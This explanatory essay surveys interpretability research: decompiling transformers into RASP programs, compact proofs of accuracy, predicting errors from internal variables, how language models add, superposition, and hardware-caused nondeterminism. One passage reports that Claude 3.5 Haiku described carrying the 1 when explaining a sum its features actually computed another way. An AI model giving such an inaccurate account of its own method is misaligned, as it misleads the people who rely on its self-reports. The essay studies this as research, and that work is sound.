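Thurnherr and Riesen used Tracr to compile about 533,000 randomly generated RASP programs into transformer weights, then trained a larger transformer to translate the weights back. On 1,000 new programs, it recovered the exact text 26% of the time, and 73% of its programs did the same thing as the original. Some of the differences in text were trivial. In one case, one program took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative counts with zero, which gives the same result because a count is never negative.

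This is less useful than it sounds, because compiled weights are mostly zeros and look very different from trained ones. The translator also had about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it translated. Thurnherr and Riesen admit that a person can need several minutes to understand even 5 to 12 lines of RASP, so extracting a program from a network doesn't guarantee that people can use it.

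Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, made more realistic test networks. They published 86 transformers, 85 of which run RASP programs. The other runs a simplified version of the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary. To make each one, they started with an algorithm and decided which part of the network should carry out each step. They then made the same interchange interventions on both and adjusted the network's weights until it responded as the algorithm did. (Distributed alignment search adjusts the map instead.)

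An earlier version of this training allowed a network to respond correctly to every intervention on the assigned parts while other parts also influenced its output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also intervened on the unassigned parts and penalised the network if its output changed. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare methods that search for circuits. Earlier tests on ordinary networks had not clearly separated two of the best-known methods, but in this comparison one of them, ACDC, was clearly better. A faster method called edge attribution patching did badly, although a modified version was nearly as good as ACDC. These results show which methods can find a neat algorithm when there is one. They aren't evidence that ordinary networks contain neat algorithms, because these networks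 were trained to have them.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, also start from a known algorithm. They set a network's weights to carry out a procedure for recognising textures, then train it on real images while limiting how far the weights can move. They warn that without the limit, training may leave the weights with no clear relation to the original algorithm. Even with the limit, the interpretation is only approximate.

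### From trained weights to a short program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract RASP programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first translate the whole network into a dialect of RASP and then simplify the result.

The translation gives exactly the same outputs as the network, provided that a fixed linear operation can replace the rescaling of activations. Transformers do this rescaling repeatedly, by an amount that depends on the activations themselves. But nobody could read the resulting program, because it has a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. With four attention heads in each layer, the two starting variables become 11 after one layer, and the number multiplies again at each further layer. One four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616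 lines.

Huang and colleagues simplify a program by replacing parts of it with constants and keeping the replacements that hardly affect the output. They also try to replace tables of learned numbers with simple standard ones, such as one that selects positions with the same token as the current position. They count the method as successful if the short program gives exactly the same response as the network, token for token, on at least 90% of inputs.

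They tried this on small networks similar to GPT-2, with up to four layers. Some of the tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting or copying a list. Others involved formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. The networks trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, and the researchers then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. Success depended heavily on whether a network could handle the longer inputs:

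| | Short program found when the network handled longer inputs | Short program found when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The program with 16,201,616 lines came from a network that finds the most frequent character in a text. It shrank to three lines, which calculate the proportion of each character and use these proportions as scores for the possible answers. A network with one layer, whose full translation had 56 lines, shrank to an equivalent program. The two networks have very different weights but run the same algorithm. But two networks that copied lists under slightly harder conditions yielded different programs.

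Another program copies a list in which no token appears twice. Suppose the list is B, A, D and the network has already written B and A. The program looks for the place in the list where the previous token was A, finds D there, and writes D next.

The bracket programs show how a person could use the result. One network had learned which symbols can come next when brackets are nested up to four deep. Its program works out the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the text so far. Since a text has one start marker, the program can compare the numbers of brackets with it:

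- Another opening bracket is allowed if the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by less than four times the number of start markers.
- A closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening brackets than closing ones.
- The text can end if the two numbers are equal.

After "((((", the difference is 4, so the program allows a closing bracket but not another opening one. We can work this out in our heads, but getting the same answer from the weights would take a computer or a lot of arithmetic.

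These results support a conjecture that transformers learn to handle longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. However, Huang and colleagues measured how well each program matched its network on inputs of up to 150 tokens. If a network makes erratic mistakes on long inputs, a program has to reproduce those mistakes to match it. So some of the failed networks might have had a short program that worked only on short inputs.

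The researchers used long inputs during the simplification, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a program extracted using only short inputs would predict a network's behaviour on long ones. That would be a harder test of whether an algorithm can predict new cases. The full translation follows the network's own steps, but a program that matches 90% of responses is still less accurate than the weights. Its advantages are that it is short and covers inputs of many lengths. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though some of its abilities might.

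### What does a guarantee cost?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of how much calculation an algorithm can save. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

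All of the networks learned much the same algorithm, which is to pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever gets the attention. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.44. For the input 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 therefore gets about

$$\frac{3.44}{3.44+1+1+1}=53\%$$

of the attention, and the three 40s share the rest. This is a hard case, and most inputs have a clearer winner. The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens for about 0.01% of inputs.

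Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that each network has at least a certain accuracy. Their proofs have two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a particular calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The other is a record of that calculation for the network in question. They estimated the length of a proof by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation. Three of their 102 methods show the range:

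| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy certified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Consider parts of the network separately | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The network has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Checking them all gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this corresponds to explaining the network by listing every step of its calculation.

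The middle method works because an attention head produces a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Take the input 12, 31, 50, 20. Suppose the network picks 50 when the last number is 20 and the only other number is 12, and also when the only other number is 31. Then it must pick 50 for the full input, which is a mixture of the two cases. This lets the researchers certify inputs with four different numbers by checking simpler ones. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so they assume the least favourable order. If the network might fail on one of the simpler inputs, they count the original input as a failure even though the network may get it right, so the certified accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

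The shortest of the three proofs finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately and adds them together, rather than checking every combination of three numbers. This saves work but can be far too pessimistic. For example, suppose two parts of a network contribute to the right answer's lead over its rivals. They contribute 8 and −2 on one input, and −2 and 8 on another. The lead is 6 both times, but the separate worst cases add up to −4, so we couldn't certify either answer. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by separating a part's average effect from its variation around that average. Without this step, the certified accuracy fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

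All these proofs use the network's weights, so the comparison is between the weights alone and the weights plus some knowledge of the algorithm. That knowledge made the middle proof about four million times shorter than checking every input, and lowered the certified accuracy by less than five percentage points. The reduction would be greater with longer inputs. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the number of possible inputs by about 69 billion, but the computation for the middle proof would grow only about sixfold, because it scales with the square of the input's length.

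However, we don't need a proof to estimate a network's accuracy. Running one of these networks on 10,000 random inputs would usually give its accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points, without any knowledge of its algorithm. A proof is useful when someone needs certainty, perhaps because a rare failure that the sample missed would be serious. Even 95.3% is a weak guarantee for that purpose, because the network could still fail on nearly one input in twenty.

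### Better explanations and unexplained noise

Gross and colleagues also asked whether proofs get shorter as understanding improves. They estimated how many free numbers each proof leaves to be filled in by observation. When they check every input, they treat the network as an unknown table of about a billion numbers, with a score for each of 64 answers to each of 16.8 million inputs. The middle proof leaves about 16,000 free numbers, and the shortest of the three leaves about 8,000.

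Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but the quality of the explanation also mattered. Some proofs simplified the attention head by assuming that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted this assumption more closely.

A guarantee can therefore be used to score an explanation, which helps when explanations conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two groups of researchers who studied the same task and gave inconsistent but apparently valid accounts of the same network. If one account leads to a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length, researchers have a reason other than taste to prefer it.

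The main obstacle is whatever an explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this noise because it has no recognisable structure. In an ordinary run, the small errors from leaving it out largely cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination unless someone can show that it doesn't occur. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to a total of about 10 in size, but the worst case is 100.

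The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention before multiplying them together. Each simplification was accurate by itself, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. One possible response is to estimate what happens in typical cases instead of seeking certainty.

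Later researchers have written compact proofs for a transformer that does modular addition and for networks that perform related operations from group theory. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), these proofs also gave useful guarantees, and more detailed explanations led to better ones. But people had to write the proofs by hand, which is impractical for large models. The paper proposes starting proofs from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes a model's activations using features shared between layers. In its experiments, the crosscoder's reconstruction became less accurate in deeper layers. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi considered getting informative guarantees for much larger models an open problem.

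### Can an algorithm reveal when a model is wrong?

Running a language model on a new question gives us its answer, but doesn't tell us whether the answer is right. Jing Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing the model's algorithm can help us tell. If a model usually gets its right answers by a certain algorithm, an answer it reaches without that algorithm is more likely to be wrong.

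They used Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, on five tasks. The model had to complete sentences with the right name, judge whether a price was between two limits, recall facts about things such as cities, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction. They also made two altered versions of each task by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as by replacing dollars with lira, adding typing errors or using names from another language. These changes often made the model less accurate. Rephrasing the sentences in the names task reduced its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

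Their more successful method, **counterfactual simulation**, uses interchange interventions. In the names task, the algorithm has an internal variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Suppose that we want to check the model's answer to "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on this sentence. The right answer is Juana, so the variable should have the value "first".
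2. Take a sentence that the model is known to complete correctly, such as the one about John and Mary, where the answer is Mary.
3. Copy the activations that hold the variable from the new sentence into the run on the old one. If the variable really has the value "first", the output should change from Mary to John.
4. Repeat this with other old sentences. The more often the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new sentence is right.

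When the correct answer is unknown, the researchers can use the model's own answer to work out what value the variable should have. They found the relevant activations beforehand with distributed alignment search.

Their other method, **value probing**, takes less compute because it doesn't need the extra runs. They train a simple classifier to recognise the variable's possible values from the activations. They predict that the model's answer for a new sentence is right if the activations clearly indicate one value, and wrong if the activations fall between two values or far from all of them.

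Huang and colleagues compared these methods using **AUC-ROC**, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if the right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

On the altered tasks, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods and was the best method in eight of the ten cases. With names from another language, it scored 0.997, while the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer) scored 0.767. Value probing was usually less successful and scored 0.611 here.

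The earlier methods in this comparison were confidence scores and probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes used activations chosen without knowledge of the algorithm, such as those at the last token of the prompt. None of these methods tried to predict correctness by analysing the raw weights. The result is therefore evidence that an algorithm's variables are better signs of a right answer than other signals from the same model, but it doesn't show that an algorithm predicts the model's outputs better than the weights do.

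Part of the benefit comes from knowing which activations hold the algorithm's variable. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on those activations, and it scored 0.81 on the foreign names, compared with 0.61 for a probe on the last token of the prompt. On the unaltered tasks, the two kinds of probe usually differed little or not at all. Many activations are associated with right answers on familiar inputs, but few still are when the inputs change.

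Counterfactual simulation did worse when the researchers knew little about the algorithm. The exam questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and share only their multiple-choice format. On the unaltered questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence. It also scored below confidence on the instruction task when the text was longer, 0.860 to 0.931.

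Counterfactual simulation also works only if someone has already proposed an algorithm for the task and found its variables in the model, and it needs an extra run for every old example. But it doesn't need wrong answers to learn from, which helps when mistakes are rare.

It could also misjudge some answers, because a model may reach the right answer in a different way, or compute the variable correctly and then make a mistake later. Huang and colleagues found signs of the second problem. In general, the better a set of activations responded to interchange interventions, the better it predicted correctness. But some activations in early layers responded almost perfectly and still predicted poorly on the altered tasks, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. To detect mistakes, researchers need a variable that the model tends to get wrong when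 its answer is wrong, and high interchange intervention accuracy doesn't guarantee that they have found one.

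## What if a network contains no simple algorithm?

Methods for finding an algorithm in a network usually assume that the network contains one. This assumption is safe for a processor, which runs a program somebody wrote. But training only favours weights that give good outputs, so what a network computes may resemble a program without matching it exactly. Psychologists argued about this in the 1980s, when they began using small networks as models of the mind.

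### Are networks only an implementation?

Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, defended a network model of human memory in which each memory is a pattern of activity across many units instead of an item stored in one place. As they tell it, the psychologist Donald Broadbent accepted that memory probably works like this, but thought this was a fact about implementation, so psychological evidence had no bearing on it. He thought psychologists should work at the task level.

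Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level. Two procedures for sorting a list give the same result, but one may take far longer. Psychologists study differences like this when they measure how long people take to solve problems or which problems people find hard. A network model predicts both, so Rumelhart and McClelland saw it as a rival to other psychological theories, not as an account of how those theories are implemented.

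They also rejected a popular comparison with programming languages. In this comparison, a traditional theory of memory is like a program in Pascal, a language designed for people, and a network is like the low-level code that a compiler makes from it. But the program and the code are certain to match only because the compiler produced one from the other. Most programs that someone could write directly in low-level code have no exact equivalent in Pascal. Neither nature nor training compiles networks from traditional theories, so a match is not guaranteed.

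The argument from different chips is limited here because it starts with a program. With a trained network, we start with the weights, and there may be no short program that fits them exactly.

Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics, which they credited to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Newton's mechanics predicts the path of a thrown ball almost exactly and is much easier to use than quantum theory, but it fails for an electron in an atom. They thought traditional theories of memory were approximations of this kind. In one such theory, words have detectors, and psychologists have to decide whether each word has one or several, perhaps separate ones for reading and hearing. In a network, the patterns for the written and spoken word can partly overlap, so the question may have no whole-number answer.

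### Smolensky's approximation view

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned this comparison into a general hypothesis about the mind. (Connectionism is the use of neural networks to model thought.) He accepted that a step-by-step program is a good description of a beginner who consciously follows instructions. But for skills people use without thinking, such as speaking their own language, he proposed that exact laws exist only at the level of units, and that any description in everyday concepts would be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

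His example was the concept of coffee. Suppose that a network represents "cup with coffee" by activating units for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" leaves a pattern for coffee, but it still includes "brown liquid touching porcelain". Starting with a can of coffee would give a different pattern. The patterns are similar enough for the network to process them in much the same way, but none of them is a fixed symbol for coffee that the network can reuse unchanged in different contexts.

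Rules can be approximate in the same way. Young children often say "went", then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". Smolensky explains this with a network that produces past tenses. At first it has learned only a few verbs, mostly irregular ones. When it learns many regular verbs, the same connections have to produce "-ed" for most verbs, which temporarily overrides "went". "Add -ed" describes much of the network's behaviour, but the network doesn't store it as a separate rule.

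Smolensky argued that to predict what a system does, we can ignore everything below the highest level that has an exact description. For an ordinary computer, this level is the program, so we can ignore the chip. For a network, it is the level of the units. This is true even though a computer can simulate any network, because the symbols in the simulating program stand for weights and activations, not for concepts such as coffee.

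Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued the opposite in 1988. As Griffiths and colleagues summarise their argument, anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that builds thoughts from symbols can do this automatically by reordering the same symbols, but a traditional network might learn one sentence and not the other. Chater and Oaksford (1990) trace these objections to the belief that the cognitive level is independent of its implementation, just as we can understand a program without knowing what hardware runs it. Smolensky replied that the argument works only against networks that have a single unit for each concept. The pattern for "cup with coffee" has parts for the cup and the coffee, although their boundaries are blurred.

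Modern language models rarely show the piecemeal understanding that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. For example, they can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. But Griffiths and colleagues note that misspellings or changes in capitalisation can affect the models' behaviour in unexpected ways. This sensitivity fits the approximation view, though it could also come from an exact symbolic program with faulty inputs.

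Tracr shows that a network can run a program exactly if a compiler produces its weights. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for symbolic programs and a compiler that turns them into the weights of a slightly modified transformer. The programs copy a pattern from one example to another, even when the symbols are meaningless. For instance, given "twice x" and "x x", followed by "twice a", the right continuation is "a a". Whether training produces anything similar remains an open question.

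### How do language models add?

Addition is a good test because it has a short, exact algorithm that children learn at school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for an algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3, which have between 6 and 70 billion weights. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and swapped activations between problems to find the parts that affected the answer. In the smaller Llama model, these parts accounted for 96% of performance when the researchers held everything else at its average value. In the later layers, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough.

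Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results from 140 to 165, and a third for results ending in 8. For 226 − 68, all three raise the score of the right answer, 158. Only two raise the scores of 148, 168 and 178, so 158 scores highest. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

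To test this, they switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, reduced Pythia's accuracy almost to zero.

Across different stages of Pythia's training, the rules built up gradually, and there was no sign that a different method had come first. This is unlike the sudden change in grokking.

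Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They concluded that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which together form a kind of helix. Going round the circles takes 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The models then add the angles on each circle, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, this gives:

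| Steps in circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of sum | Meaning | Gap between 95 and 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 | 72° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 | 36° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 | 3.6° |

The largest circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but a small error could turn 95 into 96. The smaller circles prevent this because the two numbers are much further apart on them. The line helps distinguish numbers such as 31 and 131, which have the same angle on every circle.

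To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced its activations with those the helix predicts for the original number. At the layer where this had the largest effect, it raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 using the model's real activations. A similar fit without circles raised it by only 3.09. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

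In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the end of the problem, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that combines two angles into one. They suggest that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

A third case comes from 2025, when researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another set handles the last digits and in effect stores the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

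When asked for its method, the model described carrying the 1, although the same features as before had produced its answer. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, and separately learned to do them, so its explanation need not match its method.

The feature for 6 + 9 also helps the model predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering starts from 1959, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model therefore has a reusable component for this step, though that component is a memorised fact rather than a general rule for adding digits.

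### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the difference between the two teams' findings comes from the level of description. It can't come from the models, since both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia. A neuron in GPT-J responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so if the inputs contain a helix, the neuron can pick out one of its circles. A neuron that follows the smallest circle distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. One that follows the 10-step circle responds more strongly to numbers with certain last digits, and one that follows the largest circle responds more strongly to a range of numbers. These patterns are like the rules in the bag of heuristics.

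Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons as mixtures of such waves. When they replaced the real inputs with these mixtures, the model kept roughly 75% of its original performance. The helix therefore describes the information the neurons receive, while the heuristics describe how individual neurons respond to it.

The remaining disagreement is about how the model computes the sum, a step that nobody has isolated. If the model has a general method for adding angles, it contains a short algorithm, but it may not if different neurons cover different cases and their outputs happen to combine well. Neither set of experiments settles this. Switching off neurons shows that the model needs them, but a general method would need neurons too. Finding the sum on a helix shows how the model represents the result, but many separate rules could produce the same representation.

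A network that combines many votes can still follow an overall plan. The neurons in McCracken and colleagues' small networks also pick out overlapping groups of numbers, but they follow a common plan. Nobody has shown that the rules in a language model do so.

All the models in these two studies treat numbers up to at least 361 as single tokens. A model that reads one digit at a time needs extra steps to combine the digits, so it may use a different method.

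### Superposition

Researchers at least know what variables to look for when a network does addition, but they don't know this for most of what a language model does. Superposition also makes the variables harder to find, because the patterns for different features overlap.

Suppose that a layer has two units and represents three features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. When several features are present, the network adds their directions together. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero:

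| Features present | Activations | Readings for the three features |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present, but three features together give the same readings as none. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. Most topics are absent from any given text, so a language model can often make this tradeoff. A layer with thousands of units also has room for many more features with much less overlap.

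However, we can't treat the features as separate variables in a program. Changing x in an ordinary program doesn't change y unless an instruction connects them. In this layer, if the first two features are present and we remove the first, the reading for the second rises from 0.5 to 1. Rotating the activations, as in distributed alignment search, doesn't separate the features, because there are three of them and two units have only two perpendicular axes.

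Researchers often divide a network's activations into variables with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a long list of directions and describes each set of activations as a mixture of a few of them. They have to choose how long the list is, and a variable doesn't always correspond to one direction. Each circle in the number helix needs two directions, so the autoencoder could split a single variable into pieces. If researchers fail to find a simple algorithm in a network, there may not be one, or they may have divided the activations into the wrong variables.

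### Is a bag of heuristics an algorithm?

One reply to Nikankin and colleagues is that a list of rules is still an algorithm, however long it is. This is true on Turing's account, which sets no limit on the length of a machine's table of rules. The list of rules is also much shorter than a list of every answer would be. About 500,000 sums have terms and an answer between 0 and 1,000, but the researchers kept only 3,200 neurons in the later layers of the smaller Llama 3 model for each operation.

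An algorithm is useful as an explanation largely because it is short and lets us predict new cases. A list of 3,200 rules is hard to use this way. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong had more matching rules, on average, than those it got right, but the rules gave the right answer slightly less support in total. So we can't predict a mistake by checking which rules apply. We have to add up their exact strengths, which is close to running the network. As the list gets longer, the algorithmic description loses its advantage over the weights.

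Another reply is that an approximate description can explain more than an exact one. "It adds the two numbers" correctly predicts 98% of Llama 3.1's answers, and anyone can use it. Ku and colleagues argue that an ideal model is useful even for a system that only roughly matches it, because the mismatches show what needs explaining at another level. The addition description fails on 2% of the sums for Llama 3.1 and 19.5% for GPT-J, and all three models tested were less accurate on larger numbers.

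This is a good defence of approximation, but it depends on knowing where the approximation fails. Physicists can work out from quantum theory when Newton's mechanics will be accurate enough. Smolensky said that a theory of networks should do the same for symbolic rules, and explain why they work when they do. For addition in language models, researchers have a list of failures but no comparable theory. So "it adds" explains a typical answer well, but it is a poor basis for guaranteeing that a model will add correctly.

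Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols belong at a different level. On their view, systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems that people and networks have to solve, while networks describe how they approximately solve them. This makes sense of addition, where the rules of arithmetic define the right answer whatever happens inside the model. It also means that both sides in the 1980s were partly right. But it doesn't explain the algorithm. We can work out from the rules of arithmetic that the year should be 1995, but not that replacing one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku will change the model's answer to 1998.

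## When do the chip and the arithmetic explain what the algorithm cannot?

Two chips can run a neural network with the same weights on the same input, both work as their makers intended, and still produce different text. So the assumption behind the argument from different chips, that a program gives the same output on every chip that runs it correctly, isn't quite true of neural networks. The weights and the learned algorithm can't explain the difference in text because they are the same on both chips.

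### A sum that depends on its order

The usual cause is rounding. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, illustrate it with an imaginary computer that keeps only one significant digit, so it rounds 11 to 10. If it computes 7 + 4 − 5 by adding 7 and 4 first, it gets 10, and then 10 − 5 = 5. If it starts with 4 − 5 = −1, it gets 7 − 1 = 6, which is correct.

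Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Language models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits, while the usual 32-bit format keeps about seven. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum that can have thousands of terms. To save time, a chip splits a long sum into parts, computes them simultaneously and combines the subtotals. The fastest way to split the sum depends on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work, and the number of inputs they process together (the batch size).

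Chips can differ even in how they add up the same products. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, studied the matrix units in Nvidia's graphics chips. In the Ampere generation, a unit adds eight products to the running total and then another eight. In the later Hopper generation, it adds all sixteen in one step. The researchers found this by choosing inputs that made some products huge and others tiny, with the huge ones cancelling out. The tiny products survive only if the huge ones cancel before the chip adds the tiny ones. Unlike most of the methods that Jonas and Kording tried on the 6502, this test was designed to answer a specific question about the chip.

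Schlögl and colleagues ran image-recognition networks on 75 combinations of hardware. With the same weights and image, they got up to 26 different sets of output probabilities, although the most probable label rarely changed. On graphics chips, the software timed several ways to calculate each layer before the first run and picked the fastest, so a random delay could change the choice. One chip gave four different outputs in 33 runs.

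### How one token changes a whole answer

A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so one different choice can change everything that follows. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers to the same question at the point where they diverge. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The model always picked the most probable token, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have".

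The researchers tested four models on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of graphics chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. With 16-bit numbers (BF16), one small reasoning model from DeepSeek gave answers that diverged between set-ups on more than 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. With 32-bit numbers, the share fell to 2.2%.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero so that the model would always choose the most probable token, but it still produced 80 different answers. All the answers shared the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

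Many people, including Yuan and colleagues, attribute such differences to the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish. Thinking Machines disputes this, because a graphics chip that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave the same result each time. The company blames the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. When the researchers switched to software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical. So one user may read "New York City" and another "Queens" because the server was busier for one of them.

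Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, worked out how often this should happen. The choice of token changes only if the rounding difference is larger than the gap between the top two tokens. With BF16, moving to another type of graphics chip typically changed the ratio of their probabilities by about 6%. At about 1% of positions, the top token was less than roughly 10% more probable than the next one. Together, these figures imply a chance of around 0.3% that any given token will change. If $p$ is this chance, the probability of at least one change in a text of $L$ tokens is

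$$1-(1-p)^L,$$

which is 26% for 100 tokens and 95% for 1,000.

In experiments with three models and four tests, the models produced different text on at least two of the three types of chip for between 31% and 100% of problems. The researchers then used 32-bit arithmetic and fixed the order of addition in the matrix multiplications, which eliminated the differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the remaining combination, the text still differed for one problem, and they traced this to a part of the calculation whose order they hadn't fixed.

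### When to look at the lower level

These cases suggest the rule that **a lower-level description explains a difference between two outputs when the higher-level facts are the same for both.** This follows from Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance, since the lower-level details here still make a difference after we fix the higher-level facts.

The rule applies only to the difference between outputs. Rounding explains why eight answers about Feynman had "New York City" where the others had "Queens". But we need the prompt and the weights to explain why those were the two leading candidates and why they were close enough for rounding to matter.

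It can also be hard to ensure that the higher-level facts are the same. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so if a set of tests ran past midnight, some chips received a different prompt from others. This alone produced differences of up to 37.6% between chips that would otherwise have agreed, which looked just like a hardware effect.

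Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, found a similar problem when they trained 180 text classifiers. Software often adds blank tokens so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. In the classifiers based on GPT-2, the blanks came first and moved every real token to a later position, so the network received a different input even though the text was the same. This changed the label in about one in five comparisons. The effect disappeared when the researchers numbered only the real tokens. The matrix-level description therefore explains the changed labels without reference to the chip.

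Changing only the arithmetic had a much smaller effect. Switching from 32-bit numbers to BF16 changed about 1% of the labels from one kind of GPT-2 classifier and none from a classifier based on BERT. Kasa and colleagues found that such changes affected labels only when the top two labels were nearly tied, whereas changes to the input affected labels across a wide range of confidence.

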